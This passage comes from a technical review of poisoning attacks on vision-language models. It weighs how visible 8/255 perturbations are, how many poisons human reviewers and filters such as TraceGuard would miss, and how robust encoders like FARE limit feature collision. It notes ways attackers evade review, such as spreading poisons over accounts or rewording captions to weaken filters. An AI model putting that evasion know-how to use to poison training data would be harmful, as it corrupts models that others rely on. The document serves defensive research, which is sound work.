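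PSNR adds little information beyond the pixel limit. If every value changed by the full eight levels, the PSNR would be 30.1 dB, the lowest score possible within the budget. The random changes in the sky-and-grass example would give 34.3 dB. All three sets of poisons in *DPOison-VL* score between 34.3 and 34.4 dB, as one would expect of almost any perturbation that uses the whole budget.

PSNR also understates the visible effect of blur. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) notes that blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little.

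### Scores that compare structure and features

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two pictures and averages the results. With μ for the mean of a window, σ for its standard deviation and σₓᵧ for the covariance between the two windows, the score for each window is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] × [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

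The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure, and small constants keep the divisions stable. Identical pictures score 1.

Unlike PSNR, SSIM partly accounts for masking. With the usual constants, the random changes above give an SSIM of about 0.72 for the patch of sky and 0.99 for the patch of grass. A picture that is half sky and half grass would average about 0.85, which doesn't show how much worse the sky looks.

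SSIM can still be higher for the image that looks less like the original. Sharif and colleagues replaced the face in a portrait of one actor with another actor's face. The altered portrait had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while a noisy copy of the original scored 0.87.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the score that Nightshade uses to limit visible change, comes from Zhang and colleagues. It compares features from several layers of a neural network:

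d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ′ₗₕᵥ) ‖₂²

Here ŷ and ŷ′ are the two pictures' features at position (h, v) of layer l, scaled to length 1. Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, and the weights wₗ set how much each feature counts. A score of 0 means no measured difference.

To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. In most of them, a person saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. Across six test sets, where guessing would give 50%, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Euclidean distance matched their choices 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, while features from three ordinary image classifiers reached 67.0% to 68.9% even with unadjusted weights.

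LPIPS is therefore better at ranking distortions, but no LPIPS score marks the point below which people stop seeing a difference. LPIPS also relies on a network's features, which small pixel changes can manipulate. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) includes LPIPS among the measures that such changes can fool.

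### Scores of images altered within 8/255

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, altered pictures to test programs that detect AI-generated images, and released 216,000 of the results. They report SSIM and LPIPS at three pixel limits, which gives a comparison for the poisons in *DPOison-VL*:

| Source | Images | Pixel limit | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
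| *DPOison-VL* | Politicians | 8/255 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| *DPOison-VL* | Cars | 8/255 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| *DPOison-VL* | Traffic lights | 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Real and AI-generated pictures | 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Real and AI-generated pictures | 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Real and AI-generated pictures | 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

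SSIM and LPIPS rank the three sets of poisons differently by closeness to their originals. The cars have the best SSIM but the worst LPIPS. Their LPIPS of 0.24 equals the RAID average at twice the pixel limit, although their SSIM is far better than the RAID average at that limit. Part of this gap may come from the pictures or from the network used to compute LPIPS, since LPIPS exists in several versions and *DPOison-VL* does not name the one it used.

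At 8/255, the RAID pictures' LPIPS scores have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so some pictures are much more distorted than average.

*DPOison-VL* calls its changes imperceptible, but Eddoubi and colleagues decline to describe theirs that way, even at a pixel limit of 8/255. They argue that a low score is evidence of low measured distortion, but not evidence that people can't see the change.

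### When people first notice a change

Sen and colleagues tested the common measures. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Each key press strengthened a change by one step, and participants stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could go back to the original at any point.

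Eight of the ten kinds of change were artificial, such as altering a box in the centre, scattered pixels or the area around the animal's eyes. The other two came from attacking an image classifier with PGD and with a one-step attack that changes every value by about the same amount.

If a distance matched human perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be about equally far from the original. They were not:

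| Distance | Photograph | Kind of change | Median distance when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | Cat | Box of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
| Largest change | Cat | Box of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| Euclidean | Macaw | PGD | 1,049 |
| Euclidean | Macaw | Every value in the picture | 4,402 |
| Sum of all changes | Panda | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| Sum of all changes | Panda | One-step attack | 1,068,581 |
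| Features of a classifier | Macaw | 288 scattered red values | 1.8 |
| Features of a classifier | Macaw | PGD | 13.6 |

Another comparison rules out every pixel norm as a measure of visibility. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. At each step, both versions had the same number of changed values and the same size of change, so any pixel norm is the same for both. Participants noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 levels and those around the eyes at 37.

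SSIM also failed the tests. The best approximation was the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, but even this varied considerably between kinds of change.

In several cases, participants noticed changes smaller than the usual budget. For example, they noticed a box in the centre of the panda picture at a median of six levels. Sen and colleagues suspect that the animal's black-and-white fur made the edge of the box stand out. When every value in that picture moved towards mid-grey, people needed 9.5 levels to notice the change, although it affected far more pixels.

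The attack patterns are more relevant to poisoning. Each picture has 268,203 colour values, so the sum of 1,068,581 for the one-step attack on the panda averages about four levels per value, half the budget of 8/255. The Euclidean distance of 1,049 for PGD on the macaw corresponds to an RMSE of about two levels. The poisons in *DPOison-VL* have an RMSE of nearly five levels.

The study shows that 8/255 is not a general threshold below which people see nothing, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would notice those poisons. Its participants knew that each picture would change, watched it happen and could compare it with the original, while a reviewer usually sees only the finished picture. The study also used only three photographs, and its attacks had a different goal from feature collision.

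### When a small norm allows a different-looking picture

Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people what small pictures showed, not whether the pictures had been altered. For each norm used to measure the size of the changes, one group saw unaltered pictures and another saw pictures altered to fool a classifier. A third group saw pictures with changes of about the same size that were designed to mislead people as well.

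In a test of the largest-change (L∞) norm, researchers altered CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, using SSIM to steer the search. People named the object correctly 79% of the time when the search kept SSIM high, 36% when it kept SSIM low, and 91% for the originals. With a Euclidean distance of 6, the figures were 89%, 57% and 93%, respectively.

A member of the team edited handwritten digits by hand. Changing about 4.5% of the pixels cut people's accuracy from 95% to 3%.

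Together with the slightly turned and shifted pictures, these results led Sharif and colleagues to conclude that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. However, their limits were generous. A change of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and they write that it may be impossible to mislead people under stricter limits. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a poison within 8/255 would make a salad look like something else. The pictures were also only about 30 pixels wide, so people had little detail to go by.

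### Similarity scores from robust encoders

A similarity score based on image features is especially unreliable for feature-collision poisons, because the attacker has deliberately manipulated the image's features. If the score uses the attacked encoder, the altered salad image will score as close to a hamburger and far from the original salad, regardless of how it looks to people.

Croce and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by building similarity scores on robust encoders, which are trained to be less sensitive to small pixel changes. They tested the scores on sets of three pictures, where people had already judged whether the first or second was more like the third. Scores from an ordinary CLIP encoder matched people's choices 87.2% of the time without an attack, but never after an attack with a limit of 4/255. Scores from a robust version matched 90.6% of the time without an attack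 and 74.3% with one.

They also ran an attack much like feature collision. Within a pixel limit of 8/255, they moved the features of pornographic images towards those of 16 harmless pictures, so that the pornographic images would get past a filter that compares each image with labelled examples. The filter's detection rate fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with the robust encoder.

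Robust similarity scores did worse on the small distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues collected, where the task is closer to judging visible damage. The same robust encoder agreed with people 74.0% of the time before an attack and 19.0% after one, which is well below chance.

Even a perfectly robust score would not measure visibility. Croce and colleagues trained their encoders to keep a picture's features nearly the same under any change of up to 4/255. A low score for such a change may mean only that the training worked. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed the one-step attack on the panda at about that size.

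### What an author may claim

A limit of 8/255 means that no colour value moved by more than eight levels, so the PSNR is at least 30.1 dB. SSIM or LPIPS can support the claim that one method distorts pictures less than another by that measure, provided that both methods start from the same pictures and are scored with the same version of the measure. Reporting the worst pictures and the worst regions would make the comparison more informative, because an average can hide local distortion such as a grainy sky.

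*DPOison-VL* used an AI model, GPT-6-luna, to check whether each poisoned image kept the meaning of its original. Passing this check does not show that the changes are invisible, because a visibly noisy photograph of a blue car would also pass.

Calling a change imperceptible requires showing the images to people and reporting how they viewed them. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers test with people instead of relying only on known similarity measures. Claims that reviewers would catch the poisons also require such tests, because a poor similarity score does not prove that a change is visible.

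## What people notice in altered images

People who look at a poisoned image might notice that it has been altered, recognize the concept it imitates, or reject it from the training data. These are separate reactions. Someone can notice that a photograph of a salad, altered to imitate a hamburger, looks grainy without seeing any trace of the hamburger. They can also keep the photograph, because many genuine photographs are grainy. Even on the simplest question, whether people can spot an alteration, experiments with the same limit on pixel changes have given very different results.

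### Comparing an altered image with its original

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that locate a person's joints in a photograph. To find out how visible their changes to the images were, they showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the altered version on the right. Participants rated a pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw one that didn't annoy them, and 3 if they saw one that did.

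The mean rating was 1.14 when pixel values could change by up to one brightness level, 1.96 at eight levels (8/255) and 2.86 at 32. From the ratings, Shah and colleagues estimated that a random person had a 17% chance of seeing a difference in a random pair of images at four levels, 48% at eight and 78% at 16.

The 48% is probably too low. Shah and colleagues assumed that the ratings were normally distributed, and their percentages match the share of that distribution above 2. But a rating of exactly 2 already means the person saw a difference. Their figures for eight levels imply a standard deviation of about 0.8. With only three possible ratings, that standard deviation and a mean of 1.96 require about 34% ones, 36% twos and 30% threes, so participants saw a difference about two thirds of the time.

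Some raters might also have reported a difference between two identical images. Shah and colleagues describe no such pairs, but the ratings for a change of one level suggest this is possible. Such a change is close to invisible, yet a mean rating of 1.14 requires that between 7% and 14% of the ratings were 2 or 3.

### Two experiments without the original alongside

Later experiments asked people to judge single images. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people detected over 80% of the images altered at 8/255. In an experiment by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people detected only 27.4% at the same limit. The experiments differed in almost every other respect:

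| | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 330 people recruited online | ten groups of people |
| Images | birds, 224 × 224 pixels | varied photographs from a 2017 competition |
| Aim of the attack | make a bird classifier fail | make a VLM describe a different image |
| Images per person | 10 unaltered, 40 altered | 25 unaltered, 25 altered |
| Limits on pixel changes | 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, mixed | 8/255 or 16/255 |
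| Altered images detected at 8/255 | over 80% | 27.4% |
| Unaltered images called altered | plotted, but not stated as a number | 6.9% |

Before the test, Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants an unaltered photograph and one altered at 8/255, so everyone knew what kind of pattern to look for. They then showed a second example, altered at only 1/255, to warn participants that some changes would be hard to see.

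The 50 test images also came from only ten photographs, each included once unaltered and four times with different degrees of alteration. A participant who had already seen a cleaner version of the same bird could compare the two from memory. The choice of birds may have helped participants too, since many bird photographs have a blurred background or plain sky, where a faint pattern is easier to see than on grass.

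The attack that Zhao and colleagues used is much closer to feature collision. It moves an image's features towards those of a chosen target image, using four versions of CLIP at once and matching random crops of the picture. It is meant to fool a finished model, and with a limit of 8/255 it succeeded 98% of the time on the commercial model Grok 4.7 and 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the attack is closer to feature collision, their detection rate is more relevant to Shadowcast, although Shadowcast matches features differently and its perturbations may look different.

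Another test by Zhao and colleagues indicates how much the attack method affects whether people notice the changes. Ten people each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the two versions of the researchers' own method.

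These percentages show only how noticeable the attacks were relative to each other. Everyone had to pick 20 of 40 images, so the four rates average 50% however visible the changes are. The size of the changes does not fully explain the ranking, since people picked SSA-CWA's images much less often than AnyAttack's even though SSA-CWA changed pixel values slightly more on average.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters

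A detection rate is informative only together with the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that people call altered. A participant who called every image altered would detect 100% of the altered ones without looking at any. In the bird experiment, this participant would also be right about 80% of the images, because 40 of the 50 were altered.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of image apart from how ready they are to say "altered". It assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of oddness. These impressions vary, but on average they are stronger for altered images. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

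d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share p of the values lies. If people can't tell the images apart at all, H equals F and d′ is 0. For the experiment by Zhao and colleagues at 8/255,

d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88

For the bird experiment, z(0.80) is 0.84, and the result depends on the false-alarm rate:

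| False-alarm rate | d′ with a detection rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 6.9% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 48% | 0.9 |

If participants had called 48% of the unaltered bird images altered, they would have been more inclined to answer "altered" than those in Zhao and colleagues' study, but no better at telling the images apart.

Such a high false-alarm rate is unlikely, though. Redgrave and Czajka write that people almost always missed the images altered at 1/255. People who accept nearly all of those would probably not reject half of the unaltered images. The false-alarm rate was therefore probably low and d′ probably around 2, about twice as high as in the other experiment. Much of the gap between 80% and 27.4% seems to reflect a real difference in how easy the alterations were to see, likely caused by the examples and repeated photographs.

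The 27.4% detection rate still understates how well participants in Zhao and colleagues' study could see the alterations. They judged only about 17% of the images to be altered, although half were. If they had been equally sensitive but not biased towards either answer, they would have detected 67% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 33% of the unaltered ones.

When the limit on pixel changes doubled to 16/255, the detection rate rose to 42% and the false-alarm rate fell to 2%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.85. People's sensitivity therefore roughly doubled, while the detection rate rose by only about half.

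Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255 may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack, and that even untrained people could usually identify why a model had failed on such an image. That may be true of people who have just seen an example of the pattern, but the lower sensitivity in the other experiment gives reason to doubt that it holds for people in general.

### Seeing the concept that an image imitates

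Viewers who notice grain in an image cannot tell from the grain which concept the attacker chose. To recognize that a photo of a salad was altered to match a hamburger's features, they would have to see some trace of the hamburger in it.

Perturbations sometimes contain recognisable shapes. Shah and colleagues made universal perturbations, single patterns that disrupt a program's output on many photographs, and saw limbs, heads and shoulders scattered across them when they displayed them. Zhao and colleagues found clearer shapes from the target image in the perturbations of successful attacks than in those of failed ones. But a reviewer sees such a pattern only at low contrast, on top of a photograph of something else.

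Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations designed to fool neural networks also influence people who see an image only briefly. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe the experiment in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* Participants saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds and then chose between two related categories, such as dog and cat, cabbage and broccoli, or spider and snake. The perturbations influenced their choices to some degree.

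The conditions made errors likely. Participants had to choose one of two animals even if they recognised neither, and guessing would give a score of 50%. At baseline they chose correctly only about 75% of the time, the score people would get by recognising half of the images and guessing the rest. A faint pattern could therefore influence many uncertain answers. The images also covered up to 14 degrees of the visual field, far more than the small central area in which people see fine detail.

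Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that people's choices were slightly biased towards the class that an altered image imitated. This bias can exist even if nobody sees that class in the picture. Suppose 1,000 people compare two versions of a salad photograph and choose which looks more like a hamburger. If 540 choose the version altered towards a hamburger, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would usually produce between 470 and 530 such choices. Yet all 1,000 might say, if asked, that both pictures show a salad.

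Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people make no errors truly comparable to those that small perturbations cause in networks. An attacker can start from almost any image and make a network give almost any wrong answer. Changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range made a standard classifier call it a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the perturbation. Wichmann and Geirhos believe that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile, and call this the "crocodile conjecture".

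They distinguish such errors from other mistakes people make about pictures. Some pictures are hard to recognise, and others are ambiguous, like the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Visual illusions depend on particular arrangements of shapes. None of these gives an attacker a way to make any given picture look like any other.

Their main reason is that people rely on shape, and a tiny perturbation can't change an object's outline much. In earlier experiments, Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People who saw these pictures for a fifth of a second almost always identified the object by its shape. Classifiers trained on ImageNet identified it by its texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the network.

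Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. They say it would be refuted if people looked directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and, when asked to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", chose "crocodile". The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues does not meet this standard, because it used related categories, larger perturbations and conditions under which people often made mistakes anyway.

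The small biases and the conjecture are compatible. People may respond faintly to some of the non-robust features that networks use without ever mistaking one object for another because of them. The conjecture does not quite cover poisoned images, however, because it concerns changes of about 2.5 brightness levels and Shadowcast allows eight. The argument from shape still applies at eight levels, since the outlines of a tomato and a slice of avocado do not move. A reviewer who looks straight at the picture for several seconds would therefore almost certainly see a salad.

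### Whether a reviewer would reject the image

Participants in all three detection experiments knew that they were looking for alterations. A person who reviews training data usually checks instead that the caption matches the picture, as it does for the bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini. The caption may even make the alteration harder to notice by directing the reviewer's attention to the vegetables and away from a faint pattern on the tabletop.

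The reviewer has no original to compare the picture with, and usually little time. At ten seconds per example, one person would need about ten hours to review the 3,500 clean examples and 50 poisons of a typical Shadowcast experiment. The 158,000 examples used for the first LLaVA model would take about 440 hours, or 55 eight-hour days.

A reviewer who looks at reduced images to save time will see even less of the attacker's changes. Reducing a picture to a quarter of its width and height averages each block of 16 pixels into one. Changes that were independent from pixel to pixel and typically about five levels in size would shrink to little more than one level, but the changes in a real poison are not independent and would probably shrink less.

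A reviewer who notices something odd in a picture may still accept it. Heavy compression, poor light and cheap cameras also leave visible patterns, and a rule against all grainy pictures would remove many genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes flagged suspicious details in their altered images and in one case zoomed in on an area it had marked as uncertain. Its final answer still came close to describing the target image.

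Xu and colleagues call the Shadowcast poisons "undetectable by human inspection", but their main human evaluation did not test this. Participants judged only the poisoned model's answers, which helps to show whether users would believe the model but not whether reviewers would notice the poisons. For Nightshade, Shan and colleagues limited visible change with LPIPS, a similarity metric that doesn't require anyone to look at the image.

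The detection experiments allow a rough estimate of what reviewers could achieve if they did look for alterations. Suppose they check 3,500 clean images and 50 poisons. The table uses the rates that Zhao and colleagues measured at 8/255, and then a detection rate of 80% with an assumed false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Reviewers | Poisons removed | Poisons left | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
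| One person with the rates from Zhao and colleagues | 14 | 36 | 240 |
| Five such people, removing any image that one of them flags | 40 | 10 | 1,050 |
| One person with 80% detection and 10% false alarms | 40 | 10 | 350 |

A single reviewer with the lower detection rate would leave 36 poisons, and Xu and colleagues needed only 30 for success rates above 60% in their label attacks. Only about one in eighteen of the images this reviewer removed would be a poison. Five reviewers together would leave only ten poisons but discard 30% of the clean data. This assumes that they make mistakes independently. In practice, they would tend to miss the same images, so they would probably leave more than ten poisons.

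Reviewers could do better by comparing contributors. If all 50 poisons came from one account, a reviewer with the lower detection rate would flag about 14 of them. An honest contributor with 50 images would expect between three and four flags, and 14 would be extremely unlikely. A developer could therefore find the attacker by counting flags per account, even though each judgement is unreliable. The attacker could respond by spreading the poisons over many accounts or by leaving them on websites where a program collects images.

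Software can make comparisons across a whole collection that no reviewer could make by eye. For example, the altered salad may lie near hamburgers in feature space, while its caption lies near captions about healthy meals. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, looks for such conflicts, which were greater in more effective Shadowcast poisons. It removed all of these poisons and reduced the attack's success rate by 97 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's score on its normal task by 18.8 points. TraceGuard can fail when poisons are rare. Against another attack, BadCLIP++, it missed the poisons at all four rates tested below 5%, whereas 50 Shadowcast poisons make up only 1.4% of the data. Attackers who know the method can also weaken the filter by varying their wording. In a test with a backdoor attack that uses a trigger word, two alternative phrasings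 cut the share of poisons removed to 12.7%, and the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering.

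## How adversarial training limits changes in an encoder's features

Developers can use reviewers and filters to look for poisoned pictures in the data. They can also make the encoder more robust, usually through adversarial training, so that a small pixel change no longer moves a picture's features far enough to imitate another concept.

### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training lowers the loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that a perturbation budget allows. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems, with θ for the network's weights, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct label:

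min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is an attack in which the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each picture in a batch to find a change that raises the current network's loss. The outer problem is an ordinary training step on the altered pictures with their correct labels. That step changes the network, so the developer has to search again for the next batch. A search step takes about as much computation as a training step, so an update with ten search steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

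The two brightness detectors from the discussion of boundary tilting illustrate the effect of adversarial training. On ordinary pictures, s₁ = a + b and s₂ = (a + b) + 20(a − b) give the same scores, so ordinary training favours neither. A bright picture scores 1.6 and must stay above 1. The worst change within 8/255 lowers s₁ by 0.06, to 1.54, but lowers s₂ by 1.25, to 0.35. Adversarial training therefore favours s₁. It discourages non-robust features in a real network in the same way.

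Adversarial training gives only partial protection. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attack. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

### TeCoA: keeping an altered picture close to its text

Adversarial training needs a loss to raise and lower, but CLIP has no fixed categories. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, supply them as texts. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), compares a picture with a text such as "a photo of a cheeseburger" for each category. With T for CLIP's text encoder and t_k for the text of category k, the score is

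s_k(x) = cos( F(x), T(t_k) )

and the encoder trains to minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp s_y(x + δ) / Σₖ exp s_k(x + δ) ) ]

The loss is low when the altered picture is closer to its own category's text than to the text of other categories. Mao and colleagues report that accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

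TeCoA opposes feature collision only indirectly, because it restricts a picture's position relative to a list of texts, not how far its features can move. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two consequences in *Robust CLIP*. First, training on ImageNet's categories can distort the features of images outside those categories. In their test, TeCoA training with a limit of 4/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 54.2%, even without an attack. Second, the cosine TeCoA uses to compare pictures with texts ignores a vector's length. The features (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every text, but they are 5 units apart and would give LLaVA's connector quite different numbers.

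### FARE: keeping an altered picture close to its own features

Schlarmann and colleagues propose FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which uses neither labels nor texts. With F₀ for a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder, the new encoder F trains to minimise

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖F(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖₂² ]

FARE directly opposes feature collision. To make a salad image imitate a hamburger, an attacker has to move the image's features far from their original position. FARE searches for the image change that moves the features farthest in any direction, then trains the encoder to map the changed image back to the original features. This requires neither a hamburger picture nor a guess about which concept an attacker will choose.

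The permitted changes include no change at all (δ = 0), so the same loss also keeps the new encoder's features for unaltered pictures close to the original encoder's. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They trained one version with a limit of 2/255 and another with 4/255.

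Several other methods use the original encoder as a guide. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT, which keeps the new encoder's predictions close to the original's, and AdvFLYP, which trains on image-text pairs from the web while matching both features and predictions to the original's.

### How close a poison can get to its target

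Let D be the distance between the features of the unaltered base image x_b and those of the target x_o. Suppose that no permitted change moves the base image's features by more than r. The straight line from base to target cannot be longer than a detour through the poison x_p:

D ≤ ‖F(x_b) − F(x_p)‖₂ + ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂

The first distance on the right is at most r, so

‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ ≥ D − r

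If D is 10 and r is 3, the poison stays at least 7 units from the target, however long the attacker searches. If r is 12, the bound is −2, which rules nothing out because distances are never negative. A collision is then possible but not certain, because the attacker may be able to move the features that far only in directions that don't lead to the target.

The protection depends on the ratio of r to D. Dividing all of an encoder's features by ten would shrink both r and D tenfold, leaving the attacker no worse off. FARE prevents this by requiring the features to stay near the original ones, but training could still bring the features of salads and hamburgers somewhat closer together. If r fell from 12 to 3 while D fell from 10 to 4, the attacker could still cover three quarters of the distance between them.

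D also varies between pairs of images. Xu and colleagues matched their base and target images at random, but 200 images of each concept give 40,000 possible pairs, and an attacker facing a robust encoder could pick the closest ones.

The bound limits how close the features get but does not directly limit the poison's effect on training. In the earlier two-feature model of a salad and a hamburger, a poison that covers 30% of the distance still has about 15% of the effect of an exact collision.

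### Why this is a tendency and not a guarantee

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how far features moved on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a 100-step attack with a limit of 4/255. The table gives the square roots of their average squared distances. All distances are from the original CLIP encoder's features for the unaltered picture:

| Encoder | Unaltered picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
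| Original CLIP | 0 | 30.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 6.9 | 9.0 |

FARE cut the movement to about a third. These numbers don't give r directly, because r is measured from the new encoder's own features for the unaltered picture. For the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, distances of 6.9 and 9.0 are compatible with a typical r anywhere between about 2 and 16. Schlarmann and colleagues also don't report typical distances between different pictures, so the table doesn't show whether D − r is above zero.

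Another gap is that FARE's loss covers only the class token, CLIP's summary vector, because including the patch vectors took more memory and brought no improvement in early experiments. LLaVA, however, reads the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues found that an attack on the class token moves the patch vectors much less than a direct attack on them does, so the patch vectors may still be unstable even if the class token hardly moves.

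Even for the right features, nobody has computed the true r. Both training and later tests use PGD, which finds a harmful change but doesn't prove that no worse one exists. Suppose a search moves the features by 3 units when a better one could move them by 6. If D is 10, a researcher would conclude that the poison has to stay at least 7 units away, when the real limit is 4.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD, because when they started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but accept that isolated perturbations with higher loss may exist.

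Later experiments show that the measured protection can depend heavily on how the attacker searches for changes. Schlarmann and colleagues put their FARE encoder into OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match captions people wrote. With changes of up to 4/255, the model scored 55.6 under an existing attack that took five hours and 21.7 under a stronger one that took 40 minutes, so testing with only the weaker attack would have greatly overstated the protection. The number of search steps also matters. When they tried to make LLaVA with ordinary CLIP produce a chosen sentence, using changes of up to 2/255, they succeeded 59% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000.

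For a different kind of encoder, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves a lower limit on the cosine similarity between a picture's features before and after an attack. This encoder averages its features over random noise added to the picture, and the guarantee applies to changes of limited Euclidean distance. In LLaVA's pictures of 336 × 336 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 18 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A guarantee up to a distance of 1 would cover an equal change to every value only if each changed by less than half a brightness level. Such guarantees also suit the encoder better than the whole model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying a VLM from picture to answer as still difficult.

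### Robust encoders inside VLMs

The experiments below alter the images that users give a trained model, not its training data, so they measure how well robust encoders resist evasion attacks rather than poisoning.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared light fine-tuning with much larger-scale adversarial training. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with several encoders, including a version of FARE that they retrained for LLaVA's image size. Another encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, but its developers trained it adversarially on image-text pairs from the web instead of adapting a finished encoder. Its features don't have to match CLIP's, so Malik and colleagues trained the connector and language model to work with it.

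The table shows average CIDEr scores on two captioning tests and average accuracy on four question-answering tests. The 4/255 attack takes 100 steps. The 8/255 attack is stronger because it uses several correct answers as starting points and is repeated on the most resistant images with greater numerical precision.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Answers, unaltered | Answers, 4/255 | Answers, 8/255 |
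|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 14.0% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 26.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 43.0% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the whole VLM | 92.1 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

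For the last row, Malik and colleagues also altered the images during instruction tuning, in which they trained the connector and language model but kept the encoder frozen.

At 8/255, the limit that Shadowcast uses, AdvXLCLIP-L kept about 43% of its caption score and half its accuracy, while FARE kept 15% of its caption score and 29% of its accuracy. FARE may have done worse partly because it was trained only on changes of up to 4/255.

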